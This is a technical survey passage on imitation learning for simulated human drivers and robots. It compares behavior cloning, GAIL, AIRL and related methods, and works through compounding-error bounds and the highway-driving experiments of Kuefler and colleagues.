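If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and a further technical condition holds, then g equals the true reward up to a constant. In their experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL in the training environment and did much better when they changed the dynamics and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Human driving may not satisfy their assumptions. For example, the reward of a driver who dislikes hard braking depends on the action, and g can capture that dislike only if the state includes acceleration.

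AIRL can also fail when trips end early. The classifier usually recognizes the model's actions, so the average reward is negative. In the simulation that Konstantinidis and colleagues used, a car that left the track disappeared, and the policy learned to leave immediately, which avoided further penalties. They fixed this by adding 5 to the reward at every step. The constant would make no difference if all trips were the same length, but here it rewarded staying on the track. The resulting behavior therefore depends partly on the designers' choice of constant as well as on the recordings.

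### What a differentiable simulator adds

GAIL treats the simulator as a black box. It estimates how to change the policy by trying many actions and recording which ones are followed by high rewards. These estimates are noisy and require many runs. Baram and colleagues developed a model-based version, now usually called MGAIL, which calculates how changing an action would affect the classifier's later outputs.

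They rewrote each random action as a = μ(s) + σ(s)ξ, where μ and σ are the center and width of the policy's bell curve and ξ is random noise that does not depend on the policy. This makes the action differentiable with respect to the policy's parameters. They also trained a neural network, the forward model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Training can then follow derivatives from a classifier output back through the states to every earlier action. If the classifier detects an unnatural position at step 50, the derivatives show how steering differently at steps 1 to 49 would have changed it.

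An inaccurate forward model gives wrong derivatives, and *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) warns that the resulting bias can prevent training from converging. According to *Dyna-AIL* (2019), MGAIL still takes its state transitions from the real environment, probably because the forward model alone would be too noisy.

Bronstein and colleagues applied MGAIL to city driving without learning a forward model. In their simulator, an action is a change in the vehicle's state, so the next state is s′ = s + a and the derivatives are known exactly. But this rule permits movements that no real car could make, so the policy has to learn realistic motion from the data. Although MGAIL trains on rollouts, adding the behavior-cloning loss, which rewards one-step likelihood, worked better than using the classifier's signal alone.

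### Which differences each method penalizes

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes all these methods as minimizing a divergence between human and model distributions. The methods differ in which distributions they compare and which divergence they use. The paper also introduces FAIRL, a variant of AIRL that reverses the direction of the KL divergence.

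| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Actions, in states the human visited | Forward KL (human first) |
| FAIRL | Occupancy measures | Forward KL (human first) |
| AIRL | Occupancy measures | Reverse KL (model first) |
| GAIL | Occupancy measures | Jensen-Shannon, with an optional entropy bonus |

The chain rule for KL divergence shows what separates behavior cloning from FAIRL:

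KL(ρ_H(s,a) ‖ ρ_π(s,a)) = KL(ρ_H(s) ‖ ρ_π(s)) + E_H[ KL(π_H(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) ],

where E_H here is an average over the states the human visits. Behavior cloning minimizes only the last term, while FAIRL minimizes the whole sum, including the difference in how often the human and the model visit each state. A perfect policy makes both terms zero, so the two methods agree on the ideal model. They can disagree about imperfect ones, because errors compound.

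Ghasemipour and colleagues used FAIRL to find out why adversarial methods often outperform cloning. These methods might do better because they match the states the expert visits, or because AIRL uses reverse KL. FAIRL also matches states, but it uses the same KL direction as cloning. The researchers trained policies for four simulated robots on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the cloned policy for HalfCheetah, a running robot, scored 872, while AIRL scored 8,347 and FAIRL 8,302. The gap was smaller for a hopping robot, where cloning scored 2,253, AIRL 3,425 and FAIRL 3,428. Since FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, the researchers concluded that matching states accounts for most of the improvement.

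The result is convincing about the direction of the divergence, but it doesn't fully establish the reason for the improvement. AIRL and FAIRL were trained in the simulator and the cloned policy was not, so some of the improvement may come from simulator training rather than the objective. As in Ho and Ermon's experiments, the demonstrators were programs and the scores measured task performance.

The effect of the KL divergence's direction is easier to see when people choose between distinct routes. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left or right equally often and hit it once in a thousand trips. One model nearly always passes on the left. Another passes on both sides but hits the obstacle on one trip in five. The table gives the probability of each outcome and the divergences in nats.

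| | Left | Right | Hits obstacle | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | – | – | – |
| One-sided model | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Crash-prone model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

Forward KL weights each outcome by how often humans produce it, so it penalizes the one-sided model heavily for the missing right-hand passes and barely penalizes the second model for its extra crashes. Reverse KL weights each outcome by how often the model produces it, so the crashes account for most of the second model's penalty, and the missing passes add little to the one-sided model's.

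*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* uses a similar example to argue for reverse KL, on the grounds that a robot needs only one good way around an obstacle. That argument does not apply to models of people. An engineer who tested an automated vehicle against the one-sided model would almost never see how the vehicle responds to the half of drivers who pass on the right. In a model used for such testing, missing behavior and invented behavior are both serious faults.

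Researchers disagree about how to classify GAIL's divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with reverse KL, which tends to settle on a few common behaviors. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* groups it with forward KL, which tends to spread over everything people do. In the obstacle example, GAIL's divergence, like forward KL, is lower for the crash-prone model. A policy flexible enough to represent both routes without the crashes would remove the need to choose between the models. Bronstein and colleagues gave their policy a mixture of eight bell curves because a single bell curve that covers both sides also covers the middle.

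### Does occupancy fix the order of events?

An occupancy measure records how often each state-action pair occurs, but not the order of the pairs within a trip. Two drivers could therefore have the same occupancy measure and still behave differently. Suppose a road has ten identical obstacles, the driver returns to the middle after each one, and the state indicates only that there is an obstacle ahead.

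Two drivers each pass ten obstacles per trip. Driver A tosses a coin at every obstacle to choose left or right. Driver B tosses a coin at the first obstacle and then always takes the opposite side from last time. The state does not include the previous choice, so B's policy depends on history. At each obstacle, both drivers have a probability of one half of going left, so their occupancy measures are the same and so is the expected total of every per-step cost. But B changes sides nine times on every trip, while A averages 4.5 changes and alternates perfectly on only 2 trips in 1,024.

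Supporters of occupancy matching reply that the state is incomplete. If a policy depends only on the current state, then ρ(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s), and so

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s,a′).

Two such policies with the same occupancy measure must have the same action probabilities in every state they visit. Given the same starting states and dynamics, they also produce the same distribution of sequences. In the example, adding the previous side to the state is enough to tell the drivers apart. Driver B never passes on the left twice in a row, while A does so at nearly a quarter of the obstacles, a difference a classifier could easily learn.

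The reply is correct but hard to apply to real drivers. Their intentions, moods and driving styles affect what they do next, and traffic recordings contain none of these directly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues extended GAIL to recover such hidden factors. Bronstein and colleagues gave their policy a memory that combines information over time but did not give their classifier one, so the classifier may miss differences in the order of events when its input does not show them.

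Likelihood works better on this example. If driver B is the human, a model that tosses a coin at each obstacle loses 0.693 nats each time, or 6.93 per trip. A model with memory can learn B's rule and lose 0.693 nats only at the first obstacle. The difference of 6.24 nats is the KL divergence between the two drivers' trips, even though the divergence between their occupancy measures is zero. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* proves that the divergence between trips is at least as large as the divergence between average occupancies.

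A rollout test can also detect the difference if it measures more than occupancy. Counting side changes per trip, for example, would separate the drivers. However, the analyst has to think of that statistic, while the likelihood of the full sequence accounts for order automatically, provided the model can use the past.

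## Whether small one-step errors guarantee faithful rollouts

A car that only moves sideways is enough to make the two tests disagree. Let y be its distance in meters from the center of the lane. Every tenth of a second the driver's action a shifts the car, so that the next offset is y + a. The human steers back by 2 percent of the current offset and adds some random jitter:

a = −0.02y + 0.03ξ,

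where ξ is a draw from a standard bell curve, so the jitter has a standard deviation of 3 cm. Model A has the same jitter but never steers back. Model B steers back exactly as the human does, but its jitter is 20 percent too small.

| | One-step KL from the human (nats) | Spread of y after 1,000 steps (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0.15 |
| Model A | 0.005 | 0.96 |
| Model B | 0.058 | 0.12 |

The one-step column is an average over the states the human visits. Model A's action is off by 0.02y, which gives a loss of (0.02y)²/(2 × 0.03²) nats, or 0.005 at a typical y of 0.15. Model B's loss is the same in every state, ln 0.8 + 1/(2 × 0.8²) − 1/2 = 0.058. In the human's driving, the variance v of the offset settles where the steering balances the jitter, at v = 0.98²v + 0.03², which gives 0.0227. Model B's variance settles at 0.0145. Model A has no steering to counter the jitter, so its variance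 grows by 0.0009 at every step, from 0.0227 to 0.92 after 1,000 steps.

Model A's one-step error is less than a tenth of Model B's. But if the lane leaves 0.95 meters free on each side of the car, about a third of Model A's cars are over a lane marking after 100 seconds, while the human's and Model B's practically never are.

These results are consistent with the identity that equates the summed one-step divergence with the divergence between whole trips. Over 1,000 steps the sums are 5 nats for A and 58 for B, and A gives the human's trips a much higher probability. But these sums are averages over trips the human drives, on which the car is usually within 15 cm of the center. There the missing correction is 3 mm, compared with 3 cm of jitter. The average leaves out the trips on which A wanders off. When the average is over the model's own trips instead (the model-first direction of the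 KL divergence), the sums are 105 nats for A and 43 for B, and A's is larger on any trip longer than about 38 seconds. A recording isn't enough to compute the model-first sum, because it requires the human's action probabilities a meter off center, where the human never was.

Whether model A or model B is more faithful depends on the measure. A's jitter is perfect, while the jitter in B's rollouts is 20 percent too low, a shortfall that is easy to detect. But A wanders out of the lane, and few engineers would accept that in exchange for the right jitter.

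For the same car, a steady bias of b meters per step adds b²/(2 × 0.03²) nats to the one-step error, so 0.005 nats corresponds to a bias of 3 mm. If the model otherwise steers back like the human, correcting 2 percent of the offset at each step, the car settles 3 mm / 0.02 = 15 cm off center. If the model corrects 10 percent at each step, the car settles 3 cm off center, and if it never steers back, the car drifts 3 meters in 1,000 steps. The one-step error is the same in all three cases, but the drift differs by up to a factor of 100.

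A robot's controller can amplify its policy's errors. Many robot policies output a target position, and a controller with adjustable stiffness and damping moves the joint toward it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds the probability of failure using the product of the policy's validation loss and the controller's amplification of errors. In a standard one-joint system, the variance of the position error rises with stiffness and falls with damping. Ranking controller settings by validation loss alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

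### From one mistake to a whole trip

The classic bound on compounding error comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that a trip has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the model picks a different action from the human with probability ε, averaged over the states the human visits. The model's expected total cost then exceeds the human's by at most T²ε. The reason takes two lines:

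P(at least one mistake on the trip) ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_T = Tε,

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

The first line holds because the model stays in the human's states until its first mistake, and its error rates ε_t are known there. The second assumes the worst case, in which every remaining step after a mistake has a cost of 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost could be as high as 10, although the one-step test on the same trip would average only 0.1 mistakes.

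Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. When the program receives its own last output instead of the correct one, its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

In some yes-or-no sequences, a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake flips it back. Over T = 100 steps, with an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step, a program that receives its own last output gets 4.7 outputs wrong on average, compared with 0.1 when it always receives the correct last item.

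People correct most driving mistakes by steering back. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over right afterwards. Suppose a wrong action pushes the car 10 cm off center, and the human then removes 2 percent of the remaining offset at each step. The extra offset, added up over all later steps, is at most 0.1/0.02 = 5 meters, so u does not grow with the trip length T.

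They prove that a policy has an extra cost of at most uTε, where ε is its error rate in the states that it reaches itself. The proof compares a trip driven entirely by the model with one driven entirely by the human, changing from one to the other a step at a time. Each of the T changes adds at most u when the two would act differently. A recording of human driving does not provide the error rate that the bound requires.

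Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), obtains it by asking the human.

1. Train a policy on human demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the human which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the policy that did best in validation.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of these policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states seen during training. The theorem assumes unlimited trips in each round and a well-behaved training loss that is never smaller than the rate of mistakes. This bound grows with T rather than T² when u is a small constant, but if a single mistake can spoil everything after it, u is as large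 as T and the bound grows with T² again.

Ross and colleagues had a human expert for a kart-racing game, so they could ask the expert what to do in a given situation. The drivers on Highway 101 were only recorded by cameras, so researchers cannot ask them what they would have done a meter closer to the shoulder.

### How much a small divergence can hide

Counting mistakes suits an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Human drivers vary, so a perfect model of one would still often "disagree" with the recorded action, and T²ε would be useless. The KL divergence handles variable behavior better. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on the total variation distance between human trips and model trips:

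TV(p_H, p_π) ≤ √(KL(p_H ‖ p_π)/2).

For whole trips, the total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the human and under the model, such as the probability of a crash within ten seconds. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between whole trips, which is the one-step divergence summed over the trip if the simulator has the right dynamics. Applying the inequality once to the sum gives a much tighter bound than applying it at every step and adding the results. For 100 steps at 0.001 nats each, the first method gives a bound of 0.22, while the second gives 2.2, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

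| One-step KL (nats) | KL per 100-step trip (nats) | Pinsker limit on total variation | Trips that a mixture can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.71 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 5 | none | 99% |

The last column shows how much room the bounds leave for bad behavior. It adapts an argument about image generators from Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Imagine a model that tosses a weighted coin before each trip. With probability 0.01 it drives exactly like the human, and otherwise it drives terribly. The probability it gives to any trip τ is

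p_mix(τ) = 0.01 p_H(τ) + 0.99 p_bad(τ) ≥ 0.01 p_H(τ),

and so

−ln p_mix(τ) ≤ −ln p_H(τ) + ln 100.

The model behaves badly on 99 percent of its trips but loses at most 4.6 nats per trip. Model B from the lane example stays close to the center but loses more, 5.8 nats on a trip of 100 steps. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) gives the same warning about a generator that outputs white noise 99 percent of the time. In high-dimensional data, where scores can be hundreds or thousands of nats, a loss of 4.6 is hard to notice.

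The one-step test does not catch such a model at once because the model relies on a memory of the trip so far, and in this test that memory contains the human's actions. Suppose the log-probability of human actions is typically one nat lower in the bad mode than in the good one. After ten recorded steps, the odds that the good mode is on have risen from 1:99 to about 220:1, and from then on the model's predictions match the human's behavior almost exactly. Nearly all the loss therefore falls in the first second. In a rollout, the memory contains the model's own terrible driving instead, so the model stays in the bad mode.

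A model without memory can do just as badly with the same loss. Suppose the policy in the earlier example, which had a 1 percent chance per step of doing something no human would do, instead has a 4.5 percent chance. It then loses 4.6 nats over 100 steps and misbehaves at least once on 99 percent of its trips. More generally, a policy that loses L nats per trip can misbehave on a fraction 1 − e^(−L) of its trips. At 1 nat per trip that is 63 percent, not far below the 71 percent limit from Pinsker's inequality, so no proof could lower that limit by much without further assumptions about the model or the road.

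A more basic problem with real recordings is that held-out scores give only differences between models, whereas the first column of the table is a distance from the human's own policy. If one model leads another by 0.02 nats per step, the two may be 0.001 and 0.021 nats from the human, or 0.5 and 0.52. The better model's rollouts have a guarantee only in the first case.

Good rollouts do not guarantee a good likelihood either. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* describes a lookup table that stores training images and returns one of them with imperceptible noise added. Its images look perfect, but it gives new images a very low probability. A driver model that replayed a random recorded trip would likewise look realistic but give new trips a very low probability. The paper also mentions a 2013 experiment in which models with better likelihoods were better at fooling human observers.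 All of those models were trained to minimize the KL divergence, and the paper warns that the correlation may vanish among models with different training objectives. Behavior cloning and adversarial imitation have different objectives, so the correlation may not hold when comparing them.

### When cloning escapes the horizon penalty

For years the T² bound was the standard reason to expect cloned policies to fail on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that the penalty largely disappears if training minimizes the log loss and certain conditions hold. There must be a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's own policy, an assumption known as realizability. The total reward of a trip must lie between 0 and R. With n independent demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the cloned policy's expected reward then falls short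 of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 1.4 percent of R, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof tracks the probability that the model and the expert disagree at least once on a trip. Until their first disagreement they are in the same states, so this probability is the same whether the expert drives or the model does. The model loses reward only on trips with a disagreement, and at most R on each. Because the log loss fits the distribution of whole trips, the probability of any disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The older analysis showed only that the average error per step shrinks like 1/n, and then multiplied by T to cover a whole trip.

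The length of the trip can still matter in two ways. If every step has its own reward between 0 and 1, then R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies adds another factor of T. For policies that use the same parameters at every step, as most learned policies do, the paper also proves that no method improves on the bound in general, even one that can query the expert as DAgger does.

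People do not always act the same way, and for variable experts the guarantee is weaker. The shortfall is then of order

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its reward. It is never more than R². The dependence on σ/√n is unavoidable, again even for methods that can question the expert. With a reward at every step, a modeler may therefore need a number of demonstrations proportional to T². If no single action changes the expected total by more than a constant, a number proportional to T is enough.

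Experiments with trained programs as experts fit the theory fairly well. The researchers cloned a simulated walking robot, Walker2d, and a player of the Atari game Beamrider on episodes of 50 to 500 steps, and the shortfall did not grow with length. It did grow in a third task, completing sequences of brackets. They attribute this to the longer task needing a more complex policy. They also compared validation loss with reward over one training run of the walking robot. The two were closely related under log loss, but under squared error some policies with about the same validation loss had quite different rewards.

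These results concern how much data is needed for cloning. They do not make a measured one-step score a guarantee of faithful rollouts, because a model can rarely disagree with the expert over a whole trip only if its per-step error shrinks as trips get longer. The theorem gives no guarantee for Model A from the lane example, at 0.005 nats per step, because its set of policies cannot steer back and so does not contain the human's policy. More demonstrations would not change that.

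### Models that cannot represent the human

No set of driver models contains a real driver's policy, so the case without realizability is important. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using the squared Hellinger distance between trip distributions, ∫(√p − √q)², which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. The paper gives examples in which the best available model is within ε² of the expert, but minimizing log loss selects a model at a distance of order Tε² (capped at a constant), and more data does not remove the factor of T.

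Two imperfect driver models illustrate the cause. Model C matches the human on all but one trip in 1,000. On that trip the driver is towing a trailer, and C gives each of the 100 actions a hundredth of the correct probability. This adds 100 × ln 100 = 460 nats to the log loss for that trip, or 0.46 nats per trip when averaged over all trips. Model D matches the human except for a 0.4 percent chance at each step of doing something no human would do, which adds 0.40 nats per trip. D therefore has the lower log loss, even though it misbehaves on 33 percent of its trips and C is wrong on only 0.1 percent.

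The theorem behind this assumes that the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times the model's. For models C and D, W would be about 100. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance of the log-loss policy from the expert is then at most of the order of

(T ln W/δ) × (distance of the best available policy),

plus terms that vanish as the data grow. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that fits a policy step by step, with a separate loss for each step, must have a factor of order T in the worst case. That proof uses an example in which the best policy's distance is 2^(−T), far smaller than any real modeling error, and they name this as a weakness.

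The factor of T can in principle be avoided without a simulator. Their alternative adapts a statistical procedure called the ρ-estimator to compare candidates in pairs. It computes the ratio of the two models' likelihoods for each whole trip and passes it through a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. A single trailer trip then counts for at most 1 instead of 460, and C beats D. The guarantee has a constant in place of T. Training a large model this way is impractical, but comparing K finished models takes time proportional to K²nT and uses only numbers that the one-step test already produces.

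This would improve the likelihood test with little effort, but model A would still score higher than model B because it gives nearly every human trip a higher probability.

Noise in the recordings can be worse than a limited set of models. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* analyzes how well a learner can recover the clean policy from demonstrations in which each action is corrupted with probability η. Its error bound for T steps includes the factor 1/(1 − η)^(T+2), and it proves that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings. With η at 1 percent, the factor is 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000. For models of people, this theorem is a concern when the recordings contain tracking errors, but not when the noise comes from a driver's own lapses, because those are part of the behavior the model should reproduce.

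### Continuous actions

Bounds that count mistakes break down for continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that sees n exact points of a smooth curve on the interval from 0 to 1 and has to estimate the rest. Its typical error can be as small as 1/n, but its estimate almost never equals the curve exactly. Its mistake rate is therefore 1 however large n is, and the T²ε bound guarantees nothing. The Hellinger distance is useless for the same reason when the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

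Their main theorem shows that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of measure. For a problem of dimension k and a smoothness level s of at least 2, let ε_n = n^(−s/k), which is a typical rate at which a smooth function can be learned from n examples. They construct a family of control problems in which both the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic. The dynamics are also stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no feedback control at all. Some learning method achieves an error of order ε_n on the expert's own states. But for every method that returns a "simple" policy, the family contains a problem on which the extra cost in a rollout is at least of the order of

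min{1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²)},

where L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A simple policy here is a smooth function of the state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state.

The proof depends on the dynamics being unknown to the learner. Suppose the recordings are compatible with two possible vehicles. Each vehicle has an expert whose steering keeps it stable but would make the other vehicle swing out of control. A learner that always steers straight would be safe in both vehicles but would not match the recordings, and a learner that matches them is unstable in one vehicle. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem if it uses only recordings. If the dynamics are known, the learner can be restricted to policies that keep the vehicle stable. This is probably the best theoretical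 argument for training in a simulator, as GAIL and AIRL do, provided the simulator's dynamics are right.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to human driving. It describes the worst case and assumes an expert without any variability, while real drivers' actions vary, which takes them into slightly different states each time. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids the problem when the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. The theorem also does not cover policies whose noise varies with the state, such as the driving policies of Kuefler and colleagues, which output both the center and the width of a distribution over actions. A separate, weaker result for a broader class of smooth, random policies shows that the rollout error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with additional data than the one-step error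 does.

Policies that are not simple can do better. On a hard test system built for the theorem, a policy cloned with squared error drifted further and further from the expert, and eventually did worse than random actions or no action. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better. It did better still with action chunking, which meant planning four or eight actions at a time and carrying them out without observing the state in between.

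*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit to basing actions on older states rather than to the plan itself, because the policy's latest errors then don't feed straight back into its next action. In the paper's worst case, a policy that looks only at the current state can amplify its one-step error by a factor of 2^T over T steps. Chunks of k actions reduce this factor to the order of (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the policy fits the expert over the whole chunk. For T = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10^10 instead of 10^30. A policy that acts at every step but looks at an older state gets the same reduction. Using older states has a drawback in traffic simulation, since a simulated driver who ignores the last second of traffic cannot brake for a car that has just cut in.

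Another way to get around the theorem is to sort actions into a limited number of bins, so that exact matches become possible and the log-loss results apply. However, binning also introduces rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that for methods that learn each step only from the data up to that step, the error in general cannot grow more slowly than T times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. More demonstrations reduce the statistical error, but reducing the rounding error requires finer bins.

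### Equal losses, unequal rollouts

These theorems don't establish how often problems arise in real training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) tested a setting where they least expected problems. Their expert for the Walker2d robot was a deterministic trained neural network, and they gave the cloned policies 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and a network type that could represent the expert. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts swung wildly, sometimes changing sharply from one network update to the next.

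The researchers took one well-performing policy, changed its parameters by small amounts in two directions, and ran each variant 20 times. The held-out loss varied almost linearly across these variants, but the reward varied erratically. Fresh demonstrations at every training step did not stop the swings in reward, nor did larger networks or most standard forms of regularization. The researchers attribute the swings to small random errors in each training update, which the feedback between policy and robot magnifies.

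They also prove that such sensitivity is possible in a system with well-behaved dynamics. For any δ > 0, there is a deterministic problem in which a policy error proportional to the distance from the origin, with a slope of at most δ, lowers the total reward by at least order T(e^(cTδ) − 1) for some constant c. The squared-error loss is at most of order Tδ². With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the loss is of order 0.1, while the exponent cTδ is of order 10. Other errors of the same size do no harm in this problem. Training that moves randomly among policies with nearly equal loss would therefore sometimes land on a good policy and sometimes on a bad one.

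Block and colleagues greatly reduced the swings in every setup they tried by averaging the network's parameters over recent updates, and this simple remedy never lowered the reward. Some of the other simulated robots, including a humanoid, had milder swings even without averaging. A walking robot is also an unusually harsh test, because a fall ends the rollout, whereas a car that drifts slightly can usually recover.

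On the same walking robot, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* found that log loss on held-out demonstrations tracked reward closely. This is compatible with Block and colleagues' finding that, late in training, a policy with good rollouts and one with bad rollouts can have practically the same loss. Over a whole training run the loss falls a long way, and a policy with a much lower loss usually walks better, but the differences in loss among late policies are tiny.

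## What highway-driving experiments found

Kuefler and colleagues compared behavioral cloning with GAIL on recordings of real drivers, using nearly identical networks for both. This makes their study well suited to checking whether held-out likelihood and closed-loop rollouts rank the two methods in opposite orders.

### Two California highways

Traffic in the recordings ranges from free flow to full congestion, with many cars merging on and off. The Interstate 80 stretch is about 500 meters long and has six main lanes, one more than Highway 101. Kuefler and colleagues used these recordings to train feedforward neural networks, which choose each action from the current state alone, and recurrent ones, which also keep a memory of earlier states. They trained each kind once by cloning and once by GAIL, which gave four policies.

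They also ran three simpler models. One draws every action from the same bell curve, whatever the traffic is doing. Another, mixture regression, is an older form of cloning that combines several bell curves. The third follows hand-written rules, in which a model called MOBIL picks the lane and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets the acceleration:

a = a_max [1 − (v/v_des)⁴ − (d_des/d)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v_des is the speed its driver wants, d is the gap to the car ahead, and d_des is the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing on the one ahead. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches v_des. In dense traffic the last term makes it brake. IDM also controls the emergency braking of the replayed cars in this simulator. A replayed car behind the modeled car leaves its recorded path when the formula gives a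 deceleration greater than 2 m/s². With the study's settings and both cars at 20 m/s, that happens at a gap of about 13 meters.

The feedforward cloned policy had the smallest errors up to about two seconds, but its errors then accumulated, while the GAIL policies stayed more stable. In the ten-second runs, only the GAIL policies and the rule-based controller stayed on the road for long stretches. The GAIL policies also collided less often than the other learned models, and their rate of lane changes was the closest to that of real drivers. Memory improved GAIL but mostly didn't help cloning, so the cloned policies probably didn't struggle because they lacked information about the past. Kuefler and colleagues present all these results in graphs, without exact figures.

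The study by Kuefler and colleagues is weaker evidence of a reversal between one-step likelihood and rollouts than it looks. They write in their introduction that GAIL policies assign high likelihood to expert actions, but they report no held-out likelihood for any model. The reversal they found is between short and long rollouts, and even a two-second rollout has 20 closed-loop steps, so it includes the effects of the model's own mistakes. The study doesn't show how the cloned policies would have done on a one-step test, though they would probably have won, since they were trained to maximize one-step likelihood.

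The error measure also differs from likelihood. For each scene, Kuefler and colleagues averaged the squared gap between the recorded value and 20 simulated ones. If a driver's position after two seconds varies around its average with variance σ², a model that always predicts the average has an expected squared error of σ². A perfect model draws a random position from the same distribution, so its expected squared error is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Part of cloning's early lead could therefore come from predictions that vary too little, which a likelihood test would penalize.

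### What counts against GAIL

The recurrent GAIL policy took similar actions to people on average, but it switched between them too often. On a straight road, where a person would hold the wheel still, it alternated between small left and right turns. Its rollouts matched the human distributions of speed and acceleration well, but matched those of turn rate and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) badly.

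A small oscillation can produce this pattern. If a policy alternates between accelerations of +0.3 and −0.3 m/s² every tenth of a second, its speed changes by only 3 cm/s and its accelerations are unremarkable, but its jerk is 6 m/s³ at every step. This may not matter to engineers testing whether a simulated car gets through traffic, but it would make the model useless for studying how people steer. Kuefler and colleagues suggest adding a hand-written penalty for the oscillations.

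The recurrent cloned policy had nearly the opposite faults. It matched turn rate and jerk reasonably well, but its accelerations were generally too small and were the worst match of any model's. GAIL braked hard less often than people do. It also kept closer to the center of the lane, which left it with a nearly constant offset error of about half a meter.

The bell-curve model that ignores traffic matched the human distributions very well on everything except jerk, but it drove straight ahead and often hit other cars. A fixed bell curve fitted to human accelerations will roughly reproduce how often people accelerate by each amount, even if it accelerates at the wrong times. The models' rankings in this study therefore depend on which closed-loop measure is used, even without considering the one-step test.

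One design choice may illustrate the conflict between the tests better than the policies themselves do. Kuefler and colleagues tried giving the policies the car's previous action as an input, but the policies came to rely too much on it and too little on the rest of the scene. Replacing the previous action with random noise early in training did not fix this, so the researchers left the input out.

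On the one-step test, including the previous acceleration as an input should help a great deal, because people rarely change their acceleration much in a tenth of a second. Suppose successive accelerations have a correlation of 0.95 and nothing else in the state helps to predict them. Knowing the last acceleration then narrows the bell curve for the next one to √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 of its width, a gain of 1.16 nats per step. Real gains would be smaller, since the other inputs also carry information, but even a tenth of this would be several times the lead of 0.02 nats in the earlier examples. In a rollout, however, the previous acceleration is the policy's own, so a policy that mostly repeats it will keep accelerating gently as the car ahead slows down.

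The collision counts are also flawed because they may include crashes that no driver could have avoided. The rule-based controller should not collide at all, yet it crashed about as often as the recurrent GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the replayed cars, which can't react to the modeled car, caused these crashes. For instance, if the modeled car has fallen ten meters behind the recorded driver's position, a car that originally changed lanes behind that driver may now steer into the side of the modeled car. The cloned policies faced the same replayed traffic and did worse, so GAIL's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain because a model that strays further from the recorded path also has more of these unavoidable crashes.

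### More cars under the model's control

To simulate a whole highway, a model has to drive many cars at once. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) took GAIL policies trained to drive a single car among replayed ones and had them control more and more cars in the NGSIM scenes. The average position error rose quickly because the neighboring cars no longer moved like the recorded drivers in training. The other cars' behavior had again caused covariate shift.

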